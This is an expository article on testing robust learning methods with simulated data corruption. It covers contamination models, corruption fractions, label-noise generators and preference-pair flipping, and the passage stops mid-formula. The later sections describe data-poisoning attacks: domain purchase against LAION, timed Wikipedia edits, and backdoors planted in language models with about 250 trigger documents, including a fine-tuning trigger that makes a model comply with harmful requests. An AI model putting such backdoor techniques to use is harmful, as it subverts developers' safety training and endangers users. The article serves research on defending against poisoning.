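# Testing robust learning with simulated attackers: synthetic corruption of real datasets and its validity

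## Why researchers add their own attackers

Robust learning is the study of training procedures that lose little accuracy when part of their training data is false. The false entries may be honest mistakes, such as a misread X-ray, or they may come from someone who wants the trained model to fail. Statisticians have studied estimation with outliers since the 1960s, but the concern with hostile data is more recent and grew as more systems began to learn from whatever their users send in. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that an attacker can put false data into such a system simply by opening an account. Researchers use the term data poisoning for changing training data in order to change what the trained model does.

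Researchers who propose a robust method have to show how well it works, but most real datasets have no record of which entries are bad. CheXpert, for example, is a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Its training labels come from a program that searched radiologists' free-text reports for mentions of each finding. Some of those labels are wrong, but according to *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023), nobody knows how many or what kinds of mistakes they are. A panel of radiologists labelled the test images, so researchers can compare two finished models against trustworthy answers. However, they cannot measure how much the bad labels reduce accuracy, because that would require a second training run on the same images with every label correct. They also cannot check whether a method that discards suspicious entries discarded the right ones.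 *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) lists missing clean labels among the defects of most datasets with natural label errors, and calls the evaluation of robust methods on them intractable for that reason.

Malicious users are even harder to identify, since they have every reason to look ordinary. *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies users of a recommender system who behave normally most of the time and occasionally give false feedback. MovieLens, the film-rating dataset used in the paper, has no labels for such users, so the researchers picked the corrupted users themselves.

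### The protocol

Their solution is the usual one. The experimenter plays the attacker, in five steps:

1. Take a real dataset and set part of it aside for testing.
2. Presume that the dataset is clean, that is, treat every entry as correct.
3. Corrupt a chosen fraction ε of the training data.
4. Train each method under comparison on the corrupted data, usually alongside an ordinary method with no defence.
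5. Score every resulting model on the held-out data, which nobody has corrupted, and repeat the exercise for several values of ε.

*Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise* (2019) gives an example from medical classification. The researchers assumed that their labels were correct and first trained on them unchanged, reaching an AUC of 0.924 (a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). They then flipped increasing shares of the training labels, leaving the validation labels unchanged, and the score fell.

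In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) added outliers to their data on the grounds that it had none already. Yet on a drug-discovery dataset, every method they tried did better with a small number of added outliers than ordinary training did on the original data. They attributed this to the methods also removing a few natural outliers.

Instead of injecting corruption, researchers can pay experts to establish the truth. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviews 60 medical papers and finds both methods in common use. It recommends verified data whenever it is available. Often it is unavailable because expert annotation is slow and expensive. In the case of deliberate attacks, even experts cannot always tell a dishonest rating from an eccentric one.

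### What the simulated attacker may do

The meaning of "corrupt" in the third step depends on the contamination model, a formal rule that specifies what an adversary may change, how much of it, and what the adversary knows when choosing what to change.

Random label flips are the simplest case. Suppose a training set holds 600 legitimate messages and 400 spam messages, and the experimenter flips each label with probability 0.1 without changing the text. On average, 60 legitimate messages are relabelled as spam and 40 spam messages as legitimate. This is symmetric noise, because every label has the same chance of flipping. It also raises the number of messages labelled spam from 400 to 420 on average. Wei and colleagues advise experimenters to hold the class proportions constant, so that the effect of wrong labels is not mixed up with the effect of a change in balance. Here the experimenter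 could do that by flipping the labels of legitimate messages with probability 1/15 instead, which would flip an average of 40 labels in each direction. The noise is then class-dependent, because the chance of an error depends on the true class. If the chance also depends on the individual message, for example on whether a spam message looks like an invoice, the noise is instance-dependent. The term "adversary" fits symmetric and class-dependent noise only loosely, because nobody selects which messages to mislabel.

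The statistician Peter Huber proposed a model in 1964 that gives the adversary a real choice. Each data point comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of interest and Q is any distribution the adversary likes. Let P be a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let ε be 0.1, and let Q place every point at 10. The mean of the mixture is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so someone who averages the data will be off by a full standard deviation. The median moves only to about 0.14. If the adversary shifts Q from 10 to 1,000, the mean goes to 100 and the median does not move at all, which is the sense in which the median is robust. Huber's adversary can only add points and is oblivious: as *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines the model, the choice of Q may depend on the learning algorithm and on P, but not on the particular sample that turns up.

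More data does not fix this, as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains. Two bell curves can have means that differ by an amount proportional to ε, and the adversary can still choose a Q for each that makes the two mixtures identical. Even a learner with infinitely many points, who knows the mixture exactly, cannot tell which mean is the true one. No method can therefore avoid some error proportional to ε.

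In the strong contamination model, the adversary sees all n clean points and may then replace up to εn of them with arbitrary points. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 as before, the adversary can delete the 100 smallest values and place 100 points at 10. The mean rises to about 1.18 and the median to about 0.25. The median shifts nearly twice as far as it did under Huber's adversary with the same ε, because the deletions push in the same direction as the additions. Anything proved against the strong adversary also holds against Huber's. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that a large sample from Huber's mixture is almost always one that a strong adversary with a slightly larger ε could have produced.

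A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, whereas contamination models leave out the goal. The US standards institute NIST (2025) organises its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in much the same way. The attacker may want to lower overall accuracy, get particular inputs misclassified, or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden pattern that triggers errors only when it appears. Steinhardt and colleagues describe their threat model as a game. After n clean points arrive, the attacker, who knows them and the defender's algorithm, adds εn poisoned points to raise the overall error. The defender then trains on all the points. The researchers assume this much knowledge because, they argue, relying on secrecy is poor security practice and a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details anyway. Their attacker can add data but not edit it, because systems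 collect new reviews and feedback all the time, whereas changing old records would require a break-in.

### What a handful of attacks can prove

A typical theorem in robust learning bounds the error for every adversary that the contamination model allows. *Sever* is an algorithm that fits a model, discards the training points that pull the fit hardest in a common direction, and fits again. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a guarantee for it based on gradients, the directions in which individual points would push the model's parameters. If the gradients of the good points have a spread of at most σ in every direction, and their average is close to the true gradient, then with probability at least 9/10 the algorithm ends at parameters that no small adjustment could much improve. The remaining room for improvement is proportional to σ√ε, plus any imprecision in the underlying fitting procedure.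 The theorem allows the adversary to replace points, but the experiments in the same paper only add them.

No list of experiments could confirm such a theorem. In the spam example, an adversary who flips exactly 100 of 1,000 labels can choose them in more than 10^139 ways, even without changing the text of any message. Each test measures the damage from one of these choices, so the largest damage found is only a lower limit on the worst case. Steinhardt and colleagues conclude that a defence that succeeds against a known set of attacks may still fail against a new one. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes traditional defences as often specific to one attack or one model, with some failing against novel attacks and others not applying to training in general.

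An experimenter learns much more when a method fails. If a permitted attack pushes the error above a proven bound, either the dataset violates a condition of the theorem (the good gradients may be more spread out than assumed) or the proof or code contains a mistake. If no theorem covers the method, one damaging attack establishes a weakness, at least against an attacker with the knowledge and budget the experimenter allowed.

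### The case for injection

Even so, injecting false data has advantages over using naturally corrupted data. The experimenter knows exactly which entries are false, and can count how many a method caught and how many good ones it discarded. The experimenter can also compare the results with those on the same data before the corruption was added, a version that naturally corrupted datasets lack, though this original data may contain errors of its own.

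Researchers can also choose how much of the data to corrupt, starting with 1%, then 2%, then 10%. A dataset with natural errors has only one level of corruption, which is usually unknown. Medical researchers have varied the level this way to learn how sensitive some models are to corruption. Wei and colleagues cite one study in which randomly flipping 2% of labels significantly reduced accuracy on chest X-rays, and another in which flipping 10% greatly increased a neural network's error on new cases. Another laboratory can also regenerate the same corrupted copy and run a new method on it, which nobody can do with an attack that happened once on a company's servers.

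Adding their own corruption also lets researchers compare experiments with theory. If an experiment follows the same contamination model as a theorem, the corruption rate ε that the researcher sets can be the same ε that appears in the theorem. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the best achievable error grows in proportion to ε for bell-curve data, and to √ε for data with merely bounded variance. Raising corruption from 1% to 4% therefore quadruples the unavoidable error in the first case and doubles it in the second, and researchers can compare their measured errors with those rates. Perhaps the best argument, which comes from security practice, is that injecting corruption lets defenders study an attack before anyone has launched it, while tests that use only recorded attacks are limited to those that have already happened.

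### Two kinds of validity

All of this gives the experimenter control over the test, but a well-controlled test can still measure the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that a language model benchmark can produce the same score every time while covering too little of what it is meant to cover. Psychologists faced this problem earlier, with tests of traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly, and their vocabulary is useful here.

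Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. For the protocol above, the claim is robustness to attack. Predictive validity is narrower and easier to check. It is the degree to which results on the test predict later results in the setting that matters, which here means whether results on injected corruption predict results on real corruption. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, while 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Those figures come from a neighbouring field and do not transfer directly to robust learning, but they suggest that researchers can easily overlook validity.

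In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) use the formula M ∧ A → I to express that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Suppose method X loses 2 points of accuracy when an experimenter flips 10% of labels at random, and method Y loses 5. This result covers only random flips on that dataset. To infer that X protects better against paid reviewers, we must also assume something about how paid reviewers behave.

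The assumptions researchers need depend on what they want to infer. In a case study of ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the dataset using the original procedure. Models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Something similar could hold for injected corruption. If X lost 12 points to real attackers and Y lost 15, the protocol would have badly understated the danger but still picked the right method. The analogy is imperfect, however, because nobody chose the new ImageNet images to make the leading model fail. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can pick exactly the data it handles worst, which may reverse the order of X and Y.

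Researchers need evidence that the injected corruption resembles what attackers do and that it ranks methods as real attacks would. One does not guarantee the other, since crude random flips might happen to rank methods correctly, while a faithful copy of one attack might give misleading results about the next.

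## What a corruption fraction counts, and which fractions are realistic

"10% corruption" may mean several different things. If an experimenter replaces 100 of 1,000 clean records with false ones, 10% of the training set is false. If the experimenter adds 100 false records instead, the set grows to 1,100 and the false share is 9.1%. In general, adding εn false records to n clean ones gives a false share of ε/(1 + ε). The attack in Steinhardt and colleagues' paper adds records this way.

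The gap between replacing and adding records widens as ε grows. In a dataset of 1,000 records, replacing 400 makes 40% of the data false, while adding 400 makes only 28.6% false, and reaching 40% would take 667 added records. Replacement also removes good data, leaving the learner with 600 original records instead of 1,000. In both cases, any unrecorded errors in the remaining original data raise the false fraction further.

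### Records, users and rounds

The numbers drift further apart when the experimenter counts people. Suppose 5 of 100 annotators are hostile, and each of them labels 400 items while each honest annotator labels 100. The hostile ones supply 2,000 of 11,500 labels, or 17.4%. If a share ε of annotators is hostile and each does r times as much work as an honest one, their share of the labels is

εr / (εr + 1 − ε).

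This assumes that hostile annotators lie every time. If they lie on only half of their items to avoid detection, the share of false annotations falls to 8.7%.

Both quantities vary in an experiment on federated learning, where many clients keep their data and send model updates to a server. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one model to detect spam text messages and another to detect malicious Android apps, each with 200 simulated clients. They varied the share of clients under attack and, separately, the share of labels flipped on each attacked client. Multiplying the two gives only the approximate share of all labels that are false, because clients hold different amounts of data. The table pairs runs with the same product and gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

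| False labels overall | How Bi and colleagues reached it | Spam | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% of clients, all labels | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 40% of clients, a quarter of labels | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 20% | 20% of clients, all labels | 9.68 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 40% of clients, half of labels | 4.02 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 30% of clients, all labels | 41.83 | 3.25 |
| 30% | 40% of clients, three quarters of labels | 45.79 | 1.54 |

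For spam, the overall share of false labels predicts the damage far better than the share of clients under attack. With 40% of clients under attack, the loss ranges from under 1 point to over 45. The system in the second row withstands an attack on 40% of its clients, but only 10% of the labels in that run are false.

In recommendation, the share of users corrupted can be 50 times the share of rounds corrupted. Wang and colleagues corrupted 10% of their 1,000 MovieLens users, but only during the first 20,000 of 1,000,000 rounds. Since users arrive at random, about 2,000 rounds, or 0.2% of the total, had false feedback. Neither percentage describes the attack well on its own, because false feedback made up about 10% of the early data, when the system was still learning what users liked, and none of the later data.

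Wang and colleagues work on bandits, which are algorithms that learn what to recommend from the reward each recommendation earns. Researchers in this field often replace the fraction with a corruption level C, which limits the summed size of all changes to the rewards. If the attacker changes the reward in round t by c_t, then over T rounds

|c_1| + |c_2| + … + |c_T| ≤ C.

An attacker with C = 100 could turn 100 rewards from 1 to 0, or lower 10,000 rewards by 0.01 each. Both attacks use the same budget, but over a million rounds the first changes 0.01% of the records and the second changes 1%. Measuring corruption by total change suits attackers who hide by making small changes. It also fits the theory, because Wang and colleagues prove that in some cases any algorithm loses reward at least in proportion to C.

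Experimenters who corrupt a fraction of users seldom think in terms of C, but it can be calculated. Wang and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment with 100 corrupted users out of 1,000 and the same 20,000 rounds of corruption. They flipped the sign of each corrupted reward, except for its random noise. Given how they generated users and items, a flip changes the reward for a random item by 1 on average, so C is about 2,000. When C is unknown, they suggest using √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. Their guarantee is empty if the true C is larger, so an algorithm using this default would have had no useful guarantee in their experiment.

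### Reading a sweep

Nobody knows the right ε in advance, so experimenters have to test a range of values. Bi and colleagues used 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of clients. The number of clients limits how finely ε can be varied. In a second set-up with only 20 clients, representing organisations rather than phones, they had no result at 1% because a single client is already 5%.

A sweep can show where a method collapses. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that lets an adversary move it arbitrarily far. A single bad record can do this to the average, but for the median it takes bad data in half the records. An estimate with a high breakdown point can still be inaccurate below it. Huber's adversary, who barely moved the median of the bell curve at ε = 0.1, shifts it by 0.97 standard deviations at ε = 0.4 and by 2.06 at ε = 0.49.

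A classifier's error is bounded, so for classifiers "breakdown point" loosely means the point where the model does no better than guessing. With two equally common classes, randomly flipping half the labels removes all the information in them, which is a good reason to stop a sweep short of 50%. Results near the breakdown point are also unstable. When Bi and colleagues attacked 20% of clients in the spam task, accuracy fell by an average of 9.7 points, with a standard deviation of 14.5. At 40%, they report a drop of 98.58 points, which is the entire accuracy of their unattacked model. Guessing would still classify about half of the messages correctly, so this figure probably reflects a failed training run.

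It is also useful to look for where the error curves of two methods cross. For example, suppose we estimate the centre of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 from 1,000 points, and an adversary moves some of them to 10. With one point moved (0.1%), the average has a typical error of about 0.033 and the median 0.040. With ten moved (1%), the errors are about 0.105 and 0.042. The curves cross at roughly 0.24%, so a sweep that began at 1% would miss the range where the average is more accurate.

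Something similar happens in the spam task. Bi and colleagues compared plain averaging of the clients' updates with Multi-Krum, a robust rule that keeps only updates lying close to one another. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.32% accuracy and Multi-Krum 98.03%. With 30% of clients under attack, plain averaging lost 41.8 points and Multi-Krum 2.4. At 5%, plain averaging lost only 0.14 points, less than the 0.29-point gap between the two methods without an attack. Differences this small are within the fluctuations of training, so Multi-Krum has no demonstrated advantage at 5%.

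Plotting accuracy loss instead of final accuracy can also change which method looks better. In the malware task with 20% of clients under attack, plain averaging lost 2.00 points and Multi-Krum lost 1.74. But plain averaging started 0.75 points higher, so if each loss is measured from the method's own attack-free accuracy, plain averaging still finished ahead, at about 96.5% against 96.0%.

Which attack does more damage can also depend on the fraction of clients corrupted. Bi and colleagues also tried MIN-MAX, in which the attacker fully controls some clients and sends the server harmful updates that are about as close to the honest ones as those are to each other. In the spam task, MIN-MAX lowered performance by 1.52 points with 1% of clients corrupted and 1.97 points with 30%. Label flipping lowered it by 0.08 points with 1% and 41.8 points with 30%. Testing only at 30% would therefore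 hide the fact that MIN-MAX does more damage at 1%.

The robust rule can still be a good choice. Bi and colleagues suggest that Multi-Krum can be on by default because its drawback is so small, and their figures support this if large attacks are at all likely. The rule gives up 0.29 points to save about 39 in a 30% attack, which is worthwhile on average if the chance of such an attack exceeds roughly 0.7%. That chance depends on what attackers can control.

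### What an attacker could control

Bi and colleagues call data poisoning practical when it affects at most 5% of clients, which is ten clients in their main set-up. For model poisoning, in which the attacker dictates the updates that a client sends, their limit is 1%, or two clients.

Bi and colleagues support these limits with arguments and a citation to an earlier paper on practical attacks, but they did not count compromised phones in any real system (a later section returns to the limits in production systems). They set a lower limit for model poisoning because taking over a device is harder than feeding it bad data. They argue similarly for limiting the share of each client's data that is corrupted. A spammer can send someone deceptive messages, hoping the person marks them as legitimate, but cannot stop other messages from arriving or control how the person labels them. The argument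 is sensible, but we cannot determine from it whether the right share is 25%, the figure they treat as realistic, or 5%.

Their main finding, that practical data poisoning lowers accuracy by at most 0.14 points, depends on the 5% limit. Raising the limit to 10% would change this result little, since losses in the main set-up stay below 1 point. Raising it to 20% would change it substantially, at least for spam, where the loss reaches 9.7 points.

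Researchers have estimated what it would cost an attacker to control data in datasets collected from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that a vast literature assumes an adversary can change the training data, and examines how someone would do it. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so users have to download the images themselves. Some of the listed domains have expired, and an attacker can buy one and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards, but cannot change the captions.

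At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images each, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. Older datasets have more expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a collection of face images from 2014.

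These percentages are far below a sweep that starts at 1%, but 0.01% of LAION-400M is still about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on a private copy of the dataset, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025%. In 60% of their attempts, the trained model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted. A variant meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent worked more than 90% of the time. The attacker needs images with suitable captions, and the researchers budgeted $1,000 to buy the domains that hosted them.

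Their other attack exploits the regular snapshots of Wikipedia that many developers train on. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but an attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. From past edits and snapshot times, Carlini and colleagues estimated that such an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They did not edit any articles, and acknowledge that bans and editing limits would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

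Even if we accept the 6.5%, it is a share of Wikipedia, not of the training data. English Wikipedia made up over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much broader collection. If the altered articles are of average length, the same attack would corrupt about 5% of BERT's data and 0.1% of the Pile.

All of this describes what an attacker could have done. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for images that had changed after a domain changed hands, and found no sign that anyone had used the attack maliciously. Since then, the maintainers of six datasets have published cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader reject any image that differs from the original. This check also rejects many harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode them. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million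 matched their original hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release came without hashes.

### When the number matters more than the share

The LAION attack needed 1,000 images, which leaves open how many a larger dataset would require. For one kind of attack on language models, a dataset ten times larger does not appear to require ten times as many poisoned samples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so the largest read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the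 usual amount of text, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document was an excerpt of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and larger models were no harder to poison than smaller ones.

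Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An experimenter who reported only percentages would conclude that the largest model was over 20 times more vulnerable, even though the attacker's work was the same in both cases. Percentages can also make an attack look far less feasible than it is. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model would mean writing about 155,000 documents of this length.

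A fixed percentage therefore represents a stronger attacker in a larger collection. In a collection of a million documents, 0.001% is 10 documents, too few for this attack. In a collection of 100 million, it is 1,000 documents, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Passing a test at 0.001% on the smaller collection doesn't show that a defence can stop the attack that the same percentage allows on the larger one.

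The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller training stage that turns a language model into an assistant. Here the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an attack that gets a model to reveal its fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, the share of training data that the attacker recovered almost word for word stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% for one model, and near 6% for another, as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

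Even if an attack needs only a constant number of poisoned examples, adding more can still make it more successful. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of targeted attacks on fine-tuned models, doubling the poisoned examples from 10 to 20 raised the success rate in seven of eight configurations, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%. The training set stayed the same size, so the number and share of poisoned examples doubled together, and the experiment cannot show which was responsible. Separating them requires varying the amount of clean data, as Souly and colleagues did.

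They tested only a few simple behaviours, each tied to a trigger, and say that more complex ones may need more data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

The corrupted share does seem to matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of the tokens used to train language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative damage was roughly proportional to ε^a, a power law whose exponent a changed with model size and training length.

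If damage scales as ε^a, where ε is the corruption fraction, the exponent a determines what results at high fractions imply about low ones. Going from 10% corruption to 1% cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, to a hundredth if a is 2, and only to about a third if a is 0.5. Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2, because training on clean data puts the model at a minimum of a smooth error function, and a little poison shifts it by a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum, error rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, so some part of this account must fail.

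They propose that the cause is data in which much of the useful information is in rare examples, and they solve a simplified model of it exactly. For one setting of how rare those examples are, a is 1 when clean data is plentiful and 0.5 when it is scarce relative to the number of things the model has to learn. Plentiful clean data dilutes the poison everywhere, but when clean data is scarce, a single false record can do large damage where there are too few clean records to outweigh it. This may also help explain why backdoor attacks need a constant number of poisoned documents, since extra clean text hardly ever contains the trigger and so does little to dilute what the model learns about it from those documents.

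That connection is speculative, and Halder and colleagues present the step from their simplified model to real language models as a hypothesis. They used larger poison fractions than the backdoor studies did, and they call for further experiments at small ε, where most of the realistic attacks in this section would fall.

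## Random and rule-based label corruption

The simplest way to corrupt labels is to change them at random according to a rule the experimenter chooses, with no attacker involved. The rule is usually a transition matrix T, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i receives the label j. Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label.

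The table gives two such matrices for photographs of cats, dogs and deer. The symmetric one has a corruption fraction of ε = 0.2. In the class-dependent one, cat and dog labels are confused 40% of the time and deer labels are always correct.

| True class | Symmetric: "cat" | "dog" | "deer" | Class-dependent: "cat" | "dog" | "deer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
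| Dog | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Deer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With K classes, symmetric noise keeps each label with probability 1 − ε and changes it to each of the other classes with probability ε/(K − 1). Researchers usually require the true label to remain the most common one, as *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (2023) notes. For symmetric noise this means ε < (K − 1)/K, which is 67% for three classes and 90% for ten. Class-dependent noise reaches its limit sooner. Once half the cats are labeled "dog" and half the dogs are labeled "cat", a learner cannot tell which is which, however much data it has. *DivideMix* (2020), which introduced a popular robust method of the same name, therefore tested symmetric noise up to 90% but class-dependent noise only at 40%.

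The nominal rate of class-dependent noise can also be higher than the share of labels that are wrong. In the matrix above, only cat and dog labels are corrupted, so if the three classes are equally common, "40% noise" makes about 27% of the labels wrong.

The choice of matrix can change which method looks better. *DivideMix* reports results for two older methods, M-correction and Meta-Learning, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. M-correction was more accurate with 50% symmetric noise (92.0% against 89.3%), but Meta-Learning was more accurate with 40% class-dependent noise (89.2% against 87.4%).

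DivideMix needed a change to handle class-dependent noise. It trains a network briefly on all the data, then treats examples with a high loss as probably mislabelled. Random errors have no pattern, so the network learns them slowly and their loss stays high. Labelling cats as dogs is a pattern, and the network learns it so quickly that the wrong labels no longer have a high loss. The researchers therefore added a penalty on confident predictions during the first stage of training. Another component, which corrects suspect labels using the network's own predictions, made no difference to the best accuracy under 50% symmetric noise but added 5.7 points under 40% class-dependent noise. Someone who had tested only 50% symmetric noise might reasonably have left this component out.

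### When a random label is the right one

An experimenter who replaces 20% of labels at random may draw each new label from all the classes or only from the wrong ones. In the first case, some draws return the original label, so fewer than 20% of labels end up wrong. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the actual error rate as (K − 1)p/K, where p is the share of labels redrawn and K is the number of classes. Redrawing 20% of labels therefore makes 10% of all labels wrong with two classes, 18% with ten and 19.8% with a hundred.

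*NLNL* (Kim, Yim and colleagues, 2019) calls the two conventions symm-inc and symm-exc, for including and excluding the true label. It reports that its nominal noise rates of 10%, 30% and 50% on CIFAR-10 were actually 9%, 27% and 45%. Other papers are less clear. *PropMix* (2021), for example, describes symm-inc in words but gives the formula for symm-exc.

The choice of convention makes little difference at moderate noise rates, but at high rates it determines whether the task is possible. With ten classes and a nominal rate of 90%, the including convention leaves 19% of labels correct and gives each wrong class 9%. The true label is still the most common, and DivideMix reached 76% accuracy in this setting. Under the excluding convention, the same rate gives every class exactly 10%, so the labels contain no information. *XMix* (2026) tests symmetric noise at rates as high as 98%. For a ten-class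 dataset, that makes the true label only slightly more common than each wrong one under the including convention (11.8% against 9.8%), and the rarest under the excluding convention.

A short calculation shows why learners can survive so much symmetric noise. Some loss functions have the property that, for any prediction, the losses for all K possible labels add up to the same constant S. Suppose the experimenter redraws each label with probability p from all K classes. The expected loss on the corrupted data is then

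(1 − p) × (expected loss on clean data) + p × S/K.

The second term does not depend on the model, so for any p below 1 and with unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss on the corrupted data also has the lowest loss on the clean data. The wrong labels are spread evenly across the classes, so their effects cancel out. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes symmetric noise as an unlikely model of real errors but also as the main baseline in experiments.

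### Errors that depend on the example

A transition matrix gives every image of a cat the same chance of being mislabeled, although a dark, blurred image is easier to mislabel than a sharp one taken in daylight. Instance-dependent generators use a model or a measured feature of each example to vary the errors.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes one such generator. It first trains a classifier on the clean test set. Each training image then receives its own flip probability q, drawn from a bell curve centred on the desired noise rate. The classifier scores every wrong class for the image, and the generator divides q among those classes according to the scores. Suppose an image draws q = 0.3 and the classifier rates one wrong diagnosis nine times as plausible as the only other. The image keeps its true label with probability 0.7, gets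 the more plausible wrong label with probability 0.27, and gets the less plausible one with probability 0.03. The classifier affects only which wrong label an image may get; q does not depend on the image, so a blurred scan is no more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one.

Other generators mislabel hard examples more often than easy ones. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, review one that concentrates errors near the boundary between classes, and another that trains a network on clean data, averages its predictions over the course of training and mislabels the examples it tends to get wrong. They object that the second method reproduces the mistakes of neural networks, not those of people. It may also bias the test, because a similar network would assign these labels relatively high probability, so a defence that flags low-probability labels will tend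 to miss them.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, damage the input instead. They blur a photograph, or delete values from a row of a table, and ask a pool of classifiers to label the damaged copy. The average of the classifiers' answers becomes the noisy label. In one example, specks of noise close the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8. They can also keep only the examples that every classifier labelled correctly beforehand, so that any disagreement must come from the damage. They report that DivideMix and another popular method, Co-Teaching, fail on some of these datasets in ways they do not at similar noise rates when the errors come from unreliable classifiers. The noise rate alone therefore does not fully describe a test.

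### Flipping preference pairs

Developers of language models often train on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A reward model learns from these pairs to score responses, and the developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Corrupting a pair means swapping its labels. Because there are only two ways to label a pair, every error reverses the preference.

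In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly corrupted labels in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, left the test pairs unchanged, and trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Each setting used five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

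His main measure was the reward margin, the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, averaged over the test pairs. He fitted a curve and estimated that the margin halves with 16.3% of labels swapped for the DeBERTa model and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, changed little at first. It dropped by 0.9 points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where the DeBERTa model's accuracy was at chance.

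HH-RLHF already had noisy labels. Wu notes that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time, and infers that 10–15% of the original labels are wrong. If so, swapping 16.3% of the labels brings the total error rate to between 23% and 26%, because some swaps correct existing errors. The original error rate could well be higher. If researchers and annotators made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 24% of the time, though some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste.

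### Margin, accuracy and use

The margin and the accuracy respond so differently because random swaps weaken a preference without reversing it. Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

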